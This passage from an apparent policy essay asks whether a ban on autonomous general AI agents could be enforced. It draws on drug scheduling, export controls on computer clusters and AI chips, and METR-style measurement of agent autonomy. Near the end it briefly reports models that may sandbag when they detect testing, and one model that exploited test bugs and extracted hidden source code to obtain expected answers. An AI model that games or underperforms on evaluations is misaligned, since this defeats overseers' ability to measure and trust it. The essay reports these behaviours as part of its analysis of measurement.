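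The ruling settled the question for nitrous oxide but reopened it for poppers, inhalants that relax blood vessels and cause a brief rush. Poppers had seemed lawful because their effect on the brain is indirect. The Home Secretary acknowledged in 2020 that their legal status had become uncertain, and in early 2024 the ACMD recommended an explicit exemption. An AI ban could raise the same question about indirect effects, since a scaffold makes a model more autonomous without changing the model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill addresses indirect effects explicitly by covering AI that can "enable" other software to act.

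Sellers also had trouble knowing what was legal. Two nitrous oxide prosecutions collapsed in 2017 when the defence argued that the gas was an exempt medicine, an argument the Court of Appeal rejected that autumn. Before that ruling, Daniel Halpin read the news coverage, honestly concluded that the gas was legal and sold it at a festival (Burgess, 2021, *An Evaluation of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*). He was convicted, since ignorance of the law is no defence.

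Ireland had passed a similar law in 2010. *New Psychoactive Substances*, a comparison of European legislation, notes that the Irish law requires a more substantial effect than the British one. Irish prosecutors called medical and forensic experts to prove this effect. According to Kangs Solicitors, they brought few cases. Sellers changed their products to avoid the controls. Even so, studies cited in *Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level* found later declines in disorders from using these drugs and in drug-related psychiatric admissions.

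### Closed shops and continuing sales

Britain's ban also worked better on shops than its court record suggests. The Home Office found that within six months, 31 specialist shops had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs. One police officer reported that 14 of the 24 shops in the area had closed before police could deliver a warning letter. Use of the new drugs fell among adults, particularly those aged 16 to 24, and the fall did not seem to be part of a general decline in drug use.

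However, street dealers took over much of the trade. New substances kept appearing, synthetic cannabinoids grew stronger, and their use in prisons continued or increased. The review could not compare Britain with an otherwise identical country that had no ban. Burgess argues that the Home Office judged the Act favourably by concentrating on open sales, and that the Act failed in most of its aims, which also included limiting hidden sales and harm. Burgess is right that closing shops was the easiest aim to achieve. The comparable result for AI would be that companies stop advertising autonomous agents but people still assemble them privately.

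Putting every psychoactive substance in a single category also gave judges little help with sentencing. Burgess found that one festival seller got 42 months in prison for hundreds of canisters of nitrous oxide and another got two months for 165, while a dealer with nearly 48,000 got a suspended sentence. A ban on all highly autonomous general AI could have the same problem, because it would put the hobbyist's shopkeeper agent in the same category as an agent that breaks into banks.

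The government went back to named lists when it wanted stronger control. It moved a large group of synthetic cannabinoids to the 1971 list in December 2016 and another 29 drugs in June 2017. It added nitrous oxide in November 2023, according to the College of Policing's *Policing drugs*, although the Act already covered its sale for recreational use. Listing it made possession for recreational use a crime. People who have nitrous oxide for legitimate reasons need no licence, but they bear the burden of showing what it is for, according to the Home Office's *Media fact sheet nitrous oxide ban* (2023).

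### When suppliers change the ingredients

Governments also restrict precursors, the lawful ingredients of drugs, but manufacturers respond by finding substitutes. The United Nations put two fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017, then added three substitutes in 2022 and two more in 2024. In 2024, on the advice of the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties, it also listed two whole series of closely related amphetamine precursors so that manufacturers could not switch to another chemical in the same series.

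*The War on Drugs* (Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, 2009) examines a sudden loss of supply. In May 1995, American authorities shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia compared the months before and after, using federal records of drug prices and purity and California data on hospital admissions, treatment and arrests.

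The price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by half. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions had nearly returned to theirs within eighteen months. Because the changes were so sudden, the shutdown, which cut off half of the market's ingredients, probably caused them. The quick recovery suggests that makers found other sources.

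Even that temporary success relied on the fact that making methamphetamine uses up its precursors. Makers need a new delivery for every batch, and each delivery gives the authorities another chance to trace or stop it. Running an AI model doesn't use it up, and a person who has downloaded one can copy it, so the hobbyist needs only one delivery.

The agent does use up computing time, so chip rental is the closest thing it has to a precursor. The customer register in the British draft resembles the sales records that chemical suppliers keep. But the "types and quantities" test would work poorly on such a register, because an efficient model needs only about six chips. A supplier might wonder why a small shop needs 200 chips, but an order for six would look ordinary, and those chips could also be serving a chatbot.

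### What could an AI schedule contain?

The drug laboratories' use of reference standards suggests a more practical list. A government laboratory could test each strong open-weight model in a simple scaffold named in the statute and record the results. Exact copies of a model file share a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, so an investigator could match a seized copy to a tested one in minutes. But changing a single parameter would change the fingerprint, so the list would also have to cover altered versions. As with the family bans, somebody would then have to show that a heavily retrained model came from a listed one.

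The difficulty would be greater for an assembled agent, because the laboratory tested the model in the official scaffold, while the hobbyist's version has a planner, checkers, a payment card and six weeks to work. Much like police with a new compound, police who found the agent would have to decide whether a full test was worth the time and money. A broad definition could still cover the agent, as the general purpose criterion covered Novichok, but proving the case would take experts and probably months.

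A hobbyist who checked the list and found nothing on it like the agent could easily conclude, like Halpin, that the agent was legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids that misunderstanding by stating that its schedules exist for verification. An AI statute with a list would need a similar sentence, or people would assume that any model missing from the list is permitted.

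## What has export law learned about machines built from permitted parts?

Governments require a licence to export certain goods, including "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They often define a controlled machine by its performance, and buyers who could not get a powerful machine have joined several weaker ones instead. Export rules apply mainly when something crosses a border, so they would not stop the hobbyist from building an agent at home. But regulators have spent decades working out how to measure a machine that the buyer assembles after the sale.

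### Clusters above the limit

In 1991 the United States began rating computers for export in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which manufacturers calculated from the processors' design. In August 2000 President Clinton raised the limit for countries such as Russia and China to 28,000 MTOPS, and any faster computer needed a licence. That December the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, called the system ineffective. According to its report *Export Controls* (2000), engineers had already linked readily available computers into clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit.

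Manufacturers expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001. Each would be under the limit, but three together would nominally reach 78,000. A cluster loses some of that performance because its machines must pass data to each other. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. But joining the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and the necessary software was widely available.

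Clusters had some of the same weaknesses as teams of AI agents. Officials at Los Alamos, another government laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Some problems also couldn't be split into parts for separate machines to solve simultaneously. A limit on single machines could still be effective for those problems, much as a cap on individual models would matter most for tasks in which every step depends on the last.

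The limit also rose with the market. Officials had chosen 28,000 MTOPS because it was slightly above the 26,000 expected of coming machines, which they did not think they could control. In January 2002 the President raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). It had risen almost sevenfold from 28,000 in 17 months.

### Parts designed to be combined

The export rules did cover some parts. The *Commerce Control List* (October 2001) included electronic assemblies "specially designed or modified" to improve performance "by aggregation" of computing elements, if the combined machine would exceed the limit for a complete computer. It covered them even if each assembly was below the limit when shipped, so a seller could not avoid the rule by sending a computer in pieces. Officials in effect rated an assembly by the largest machine it was designed to build,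 and the list excluded assemblies designed for a product range whose largest version stayed under the limit.

This entry, 4A003.c, was already on the list in 1998 (Federal Register, 1998), but it did not prevent clustering. Engineers could build clusters from personal computers and ordinary network equipment that were not specially designed for clustering.

American regulators defined "specially designed" in detail in 2013. An item qualifies if its development gave it the properties responsible for reaching the controlled performance, or if it is a part or software for use with a controlled item. Several exceptions release items that meet this test. One covers a part that is equivalent to one in an uncontrolled product. Another covers a part that its developers intended for both controlled and uncontrolled products, if documents written during development prove it.

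If an AI law banned scaffolds specially designed for a forbidden agent, a general tool such as LangGraph would probably be exempt. The hobbyist's planner might not be, unless the project notes showed that it was also meant for ordinary assistants. Anyone who knew the rule could write such a note when starting a project, so the test would mostly catch people who were careless or open about what they were building.

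### When 256 computers count as one

In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, explains in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the old formula treated cheap commodity computers as equivalent to specialised supercomputers. The new one counts only additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations rely on. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, a type used in supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop, based on a trillion operations per second.

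The department set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops, partly because China already had clusters of ordinary parts among the world's 500 fastest computers. It chose to concentrate on proprietary machines, which it could still control. Its technical guide, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), rates a cluster on an ordinary network such as Ethernet by its fastest single computer alone. If a specially designed network joins the processors, the exporter must add up the performance of all of them.

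One of the guide's examples is a processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and does two operations per cycle. Its speed is 0.0052 teraflops, or 0.00156 after weighting, so a computer with four of them rates 0.00624. If a buyer connects 256 of these computers by Ethernet, the cluster has 1,024 processors but still rates 0.00624, less than 1% of the limit. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 equally fast processors rates about 1.6, more than twice the limit, because Cray designed its network specifically to connect its processors.

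The distinction was reasonable, since the Cray's processors worked together better and few companies could supply such a network. But it meant officials had stopped trying to control ordinary clusters. The formula also excludes any connection made by software. An AI law written the same way would rate the hobbyist's twenty copies as one copy, because only software joins them.

### Chips and performance density

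In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it reached two thresholds, one for processing and one for the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The processing threshold was 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value. The data threshold was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both, exchanging data at 600 gigabytes per second and performing 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, which gives 4,992. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which calculated just as fast but stayed below the data threshold at 400 gigabytes per second.

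The department dropped the data-exchange test a year later. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that test, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with a test of performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance divided by the area of its die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) in square millimetres. The department wanted to stop customers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would match a restricted one.

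Under the 2023 rule, a datacentre chip needs a licence if its total is at least 4,800, or if its total is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Exporters can sell a second group of chips to China if they notify the department first and it does not object within 25 days. Chips in this group have a density below 5.92 and either a total of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or a total of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

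The table applies these thresholds to some invented datacentre chips.

| Total processing performance | Die area | Performance density | Sale to China under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 800 mm² | 6.0 | Licence |
| 1,600 | 200 mm² | 8.0 | Licence |
| 1,600 | 400 mm² | 4.0 | Notification |
| 1,600 | 600 mm² | 2.7 | Neither |
| 1,500 | 190 mm² | 7.9 | Neither |

The chip in the second row has only a third of the first chip's total, but it still needs a licence because its density is 8. Three of them would match the first chip's total. To sell a chip with a total of 1,600 without even a notification, a manufacturer would have to spread it over more than 500 mm². Three such chips would need over 1,500 mm² of silicon, about twice as much as the first chip. The density rule therefore makes assembly harder by making the permitted parts bulky and expensive.

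It does not stop assembly altogether, although the department wrote that it "prevents" the workaround. The chip in the last row is exempt from both requirements because its total is below 1,600, but four of them together total 6,000. A buyer would need eleven to match the total of one Nvidia H100, about 15,800, and would lose some performance in connecting them. Chips not designed or marketed for datacentres are also exempt if their total is below 4,800, so part of the rule still depends on purpose.

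Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. It was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which is especially useful for running models. The department required a licence for it anyway in April 2025, then agreed that July to grant licences. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales to China case by case for chips with totals below 21,000 and memory speeds under a set limit. Officials had changed their minds about who could buy the chips but still used the 2023 measure of processing performance.

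The 2023 rule also controls any general-purpose computer that contains even one controlled chip, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by putting the chip inside a larger product. The Bureau of Industry and Security added that even a simple step such as inserting a card into a slot can count as "development" or "production" of the computer. A similar clause in an AI law would settle whether someone who only connects ready-made parts has developed an agent, but it would not make the hobbyist's agent illegal, because none of its parts is forbidden.

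### Intrusion software

Controls on hacking tools had to define software by what it does, with no equivalent of die area to measure. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its lists. The term means software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that it carries out outside instructions. The members agreed to control the systems and software used to create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it.

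Defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a program that exploits it, to prove the danger to the manufacturer. When the Commerce Department proposed American rules in 2015, security companies including Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition covered their own products, some of which "hook" into a system and modify its code. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* says the control on development technology would also have covered many essential research tools, such as programs that demonstrate an attack. The department withdrew the proposal after many objections.

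In December 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement's members added definitions for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, as The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) reported. A security researcher told CyberScoop that researchers doing either kind of work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad. The members exempted certain purposes because they had not found a technical difference between an attacker's program and a defender's.

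The United States did not issue its version until 2021. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, the rule controls tools for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. It exempts development technology exported for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The rule was so complex that the Commerce Department also published extensive questions and answers.

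A ban on assembling autonomous agents would create the same problem for people who test AI. To find out whether an open-weight model could run a business for six weeks, a tester has to give it a good scaffold and let it try. If the model succeeds, the tester has built the forbidden agent. Lawmakers could exempt testing, but the hobbyist might then describe the online shop as an experiment. The exemption would need conditions that distinguish tests from real businesses, such as registering the test in advance or running it without real money or customers.

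### What the seller knows

Export law also uses catch-all controls, which apply to goods that normally need no licence. An American company that sells ordinary pumps abroad needs a licence if it knows that a buyer will use them to make chemical weapons. "Knowledge" includes being aware that this use is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if the seller deliberately avoided finding out. The Commerce Department publishes lists of warning signs, called red flags, and added five in 2023.

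The October 2022 rules include a catch-all control on assembled computers. They define a supercomputer by the total capacity of the system, which must reach 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. A supplier may need a licence to send even ordinary equipment to China if it knows that a customer will use it to build or run such a machine. Unlike the 2006 formula, this definition does not exclude processors joined by Ethernet. It comes closest to the definition an AI ban would need, because it covers the finished system whatever parts it contains.

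Even with a measurable threshold, suppliers may not know what their customers will eventually build. One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security that a Chinese operator could start below the threshold and quietly add equipment from other suppliers later, so a statement signed at the time of sale might soon be out of date. The hobbyist could change an agent just as quietly and much faster by editing a setting.

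A catch-all rule for AI could still be useful against a company that rents chips to a customer who has said they are for a forbidden agent. It would be less useful against a company that knows only that a small shop wants six chips. Someone who publishes a model or scaffold has no particular buyer to know anything about, and American export controls generally exclude published software, apart from some encryption code. Renting creates another gap, because a customer abroad can use chips without importing them. The Commerce Department acknowledged in 2023 that Chinese companies might avoid the chip controls this way, and asked for comments on possible rules.

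### A brief control on model weights

In January 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended export controls to AI models themselves. Its new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of "closed-weight" models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were exempt, since controlling them would have achieved little.

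In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind and replace it. The control would not have affected the hobbyist anyway. It defined a model by an input to its training, exempted the kind of model the hobbyist had downloaded, and did not cover scaffolds. Its exemption for weaker closed models also resembled the old computer limits, which officials raised whenever equally powerful machines became widely available.

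### Is there a stable measure of an agent?

Regulators could revise their rules for computers and chips because exporters can measure or calculate hardware's physical properties before selling it. Officials switched to counting 64-bit operations when MTOPS became misleading, and they began dividing performance by die area after Nvidia reduced its chips' data-exchange speed. The thresholds still needed frequent changes, but a chip's die area stays the same after the sale, and another engineer can check the figures.

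According to the 2006 guide, a rating for export controls must be easy to work out, independent of software and open to government audit, and it must give a single number for each machine. An agent's training compute and running speed can meet these conditions, at least if its developers keep good records. Its autonomy and generality are not independent of software, because the scaffold is software. Experts found that a computer's delivered performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two, one of several problems that discredited the measure. Similarly, a scaffold nearly doubled GPT-5.4-mini's score in the experiment by Qian and colleagues.

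In 2000, GAO described two proposals that resemble the current options for AI. The first was to rate computers by a standard test instead of a calculation. Advisers warned that changing the operating system would change the result, and industry representatives said designers could find ways around any particular test. The difficulty is greater for agents because the choice of test would also determine what counts as autonomy or generality.

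The other proposal was to rate a computer by the performance its buyer could eventually reach. An exporter who shipped a machine with one processor and three empty slots would have to rate it as if it had four processors. Critics replied that buyers could still form clusters or install faster processors later, but an official could at least count the slots. Aguirre's phrase "can easily be made to perform" applies the same idea to AI, but a model has no comparable maximum, since anyone can write it a better scaffold or give it another tool. The nearest substitute would be the model's performance in one simple scaffold that the statute names.

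As a compromise, a regulator could adapt performance density to models by dividing a model's test score by the compute needed to run it. It could then apply stricter rules to models with a high ratio, since these make the best parts for a large assembly. This would identify small, efficient models that a cap on training compute misses. But the regulator would have to revise the threshold regularly as models became more efficient, and although compute is a physical quantity, the score would still depend on the test and the scaffold.

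## Can autonomy and generality be measured well enough to enforce a ban?

"Autonomy" can refer to permission (how often a person must approve what an agent does) or ability (how long a task the agent can finish without help). The hobbyist's agent has plenty of permission, because nobody checks it between Sundays. That reveals little about its ability, since a ten-line script that reorders stock every night could also run alone for six weeks. An agent that can do an expert's work, however, may need a person's approval before every step. Aguirre's tiers and the British draft depend mainly on ability, because they concern what a system could do with little oversight, but permission is much easier to measure.

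### Reading permission from code and from use

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's permission to act as a design choice separate from its ability. It describes five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only watch the agent and stop it, which is roughly the hobbyist's position. If the scaffold had to ask before each payment, the hobbyist would become an approver, although the agent would be no less able.

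An inspector can often determine an agent's level of autonomy without running it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores the code around a model by what the agent can affect and how people can oversee it. In the hobbyist's few thousand lines, an inspector would find a payment card, an email account and no approval step. But an inspector can't tell from code whether the person who clicks "approve" reads the request first, and the score changes whenever somebody edits the relevant line.

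Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. A law that measured oversight by counting approvals might wrongly treat this change as a loss of oversight.

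Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, according to a passage from the study reposted on Ftrain. Such figures come from a company that can observe how customers use its product. When a hobbyist runs an open-weight model on rented chips, the only detailed records may be the hobbyist's own logs.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives skilled professionals and AI agents the same self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures a task's length as the average time taken by the people who complete it, then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

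If h is this 50% horizon, t is the length of a task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Suppose that h is 40 hours and β is 1. The odds of success on a task are then 40 hours divided by the task's length. The agent has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success, on ten-hour tasks, and reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or shorter. A statute that used the time horizon would therefore have to specify a success rate, because the same agent has a horizon of 40 hours at 50% and about 24 minutes at 99%. METR reports horizons for 50% and 80% but not for 99%. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more short tasks, and the result would be very sensitive to a few faulty ones.

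The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Much of the hobbyist's bookkeeping is a one-minute task repeated thousands of times, so six weeks of it would not be evidence of a long horizon. The survey of soil research might be better evidence, if its later parts depended on the agent's earlier findings. A definition like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which refers to operating autonomously for long periods, could cover both kinds of work unless it specified one.

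METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow from one week of work to four in about seven months. A threshold that seemed remote when legislators debated it could be out of date before the law took effect.

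### How wide are the error bars?

The time horizon is least certain for the strongest agents, the ones a ban would target. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that the task suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks alone often made the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Reasonable alternatives to the usual curve lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

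Claude Opus 4.6 shows how imprecise the estimates become near the top of the range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's estimated horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a law with a 24-hour threshold could not have classified it. The top of the interval is about 12.5 times the bottom, a gap equal to 13 months of progress at the current rate of doubling. Understanding AI explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its ability ended. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". By May 2026, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

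The longer tasks added in November raise that ceiling, but someone has to establish how long they take people, and Cotra notes that for long tasks METR more often relied on estimates than on timed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The rate of doubling changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves varied much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. This uncertainty matters less for forecasters, who mainly care about the trend, than for a ban, which has to classify individual systems.

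Task length is also an uneven scale for measuring an agent's ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, but difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A threshold between 2 and 30 minutes would separate agents that hardly differ in ability.

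The tasks also favour work that a program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks in METR's November update that needed judgement. Models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. An agent with a one-week horizon in software may thus need help within an hour on other work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

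### A single score for generality

A ban on general AI needs some way to measure breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score based on a theory of intelligence that psychologists developed from human test results. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, each worth 10% of the score. A system that matched a well-educated adult in all ten would score 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

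The score is clear and covers much more than software. But a system with full marks in eight abilities and none in the other two scores 80%, the same as a system with 80% in all ten. The two systems could pose very different risks. The score also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, while Aguirre's top licensing tier refers to experts and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill refers to human performance in "most domains or tasks".

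Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no marks for storing new long-term memories. They regard workarounds for such gaps, such as giving a model very long inputs, as hiding a weakness rather than fixing it. That makes sense for a definition of intelligence, but the drafter of a ban on finished systems, including assembled agents, would have to give workarounds full credit. The hobbyist's shared database, for example, helped the agent keep working for six weeks.

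Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares two models with similar overall scores, GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A law that capped the overall score at 165 would ban GPT-6 Astra and permit Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering.

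A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work that Epoch's staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Of these tests, this one comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "expert-level work". But the tasks and the standard both come from one research institute, and an accountant would have chosen different tasks.

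### One model, two scores

All these results measure a model together with its setup. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one, according to figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A law banning any system that scored above 80% would prohibit the model with the adapted setup but allow it with the standard one. A regulator could not apply a standard correction, because the effect of the setup varies between tests. On METR's software tasks, the choice between ordinary scaffolds made almost no difference.

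Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. METR tries a new model on a small practice set, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and checks that the limit on text did not cut the agent short. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A tester with less skill or money would probably get a lower score from the same model.

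A test gives only a lower bound on what an agent can do, because an agent that fails a task might complete it with better instructions or another tool. A successful test therefore helps a prosecutor, but a careful hobbyist cannot use failed tests to establish that an agent is legal. A police laboratory could also improve the seized scaffold until the agent passed, and would then be testing an agent that the defendant never had. The statute would have to specify whether "can" refers to the agent as found or to the best agent that a tester could make from it.

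Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, perhaps by performing below their ability. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" as models improve (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A tester can make a test look more like real work, which for the hobbyist's agent would mean simulating a convincing shop and its suppliers for six weeks.

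Cheating is another source of doubt about these measurements. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with that scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR concluded that the resulting time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored these attempts, and that the wording of the scaffold's prompts could affect how often they happened. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring skill at the task. But for a ban aimed at agents that escape control, an agent that cheats may be more worrying than one that passes honestly.

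### How many tasks would prove it?

Suppose a statute bans agents that can complete at least 80% of the tasks in an official test. Even if everyone agrees on the setup, the tasks are only a sample of the work the agent might do. With n independent tasks and a true success rate p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

An agent that completes 40 of 50 tasks has a measured success rate of 80%, with a 95% margin of error of 11 percentage points, so its true rate might be 69% or 91%. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, reducing it to 3 points takes about 680 tasks.

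A prosecutor would want a result that an agent exactly at the limit would rarely reach by luck. The table gives the number of passes needed to keep that chance below 5%. The last column is for an agent with a true pass rate of 86%, clearly over the limit.

| Tasks in the test | Margin of error at 80% | Passes needed | Chance that an 86% agent gets enough passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | 45 | 28% |
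| 100 | 8 points | 87 | 46% |
| 230 | 5 points | 195 | 74% |
| 680 | 3 points | 562 | 99% |

With 50 tasks, an agent that breaks the law would escape detection nearly three times in four. The regulator could lower the pass mark, but would then wrongly condemn more agents that are just within the limit. Even a 5% chance of wrongly condemning such an agent may be too high for a criminal trial. To bring that chance below 1%, the pass mark would have to be 47 out of 50.

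Running 50 tasks six times each gives a tester less information than running 300 different tasks, because an agent often gets the same result every time. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks in the 90-minute to three-hour range and always failed on another third. The tester therefore needs new tasks, which are expensive. If each takes an expert a working week, timing one person on each of 680 tasks would take about 14 years of work. The tester would also have to keep the tasks secret so that developers could not train on them, and that secrecy would make it harder for a defendant to argue that the tasks were unfair.

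### Perplexity

Some of these problems would disappear if a regulator could measure the model without giving it tasks. Pretraining loss, the basis of the common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed on 22 November, can be measured this way. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) expresses it as perplexity. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

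OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7) and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Under his proposal, no company would cross the agreed limits until people were better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, supported common limits in an essay on 30 November but named no outside body to check them.

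Loss reflects gains in efficiency, unlike a count of training compute. A METR employee, speaking personally, preferred loss to compute for that reason in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

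But the measure ignores training after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously in those three years. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss near 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5, because o1 had more training after pretraining. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

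In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models. If the same were true at the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it would be, particularly once a cap gave companies a reason to concentrate on improvements that don't lower perplexity.

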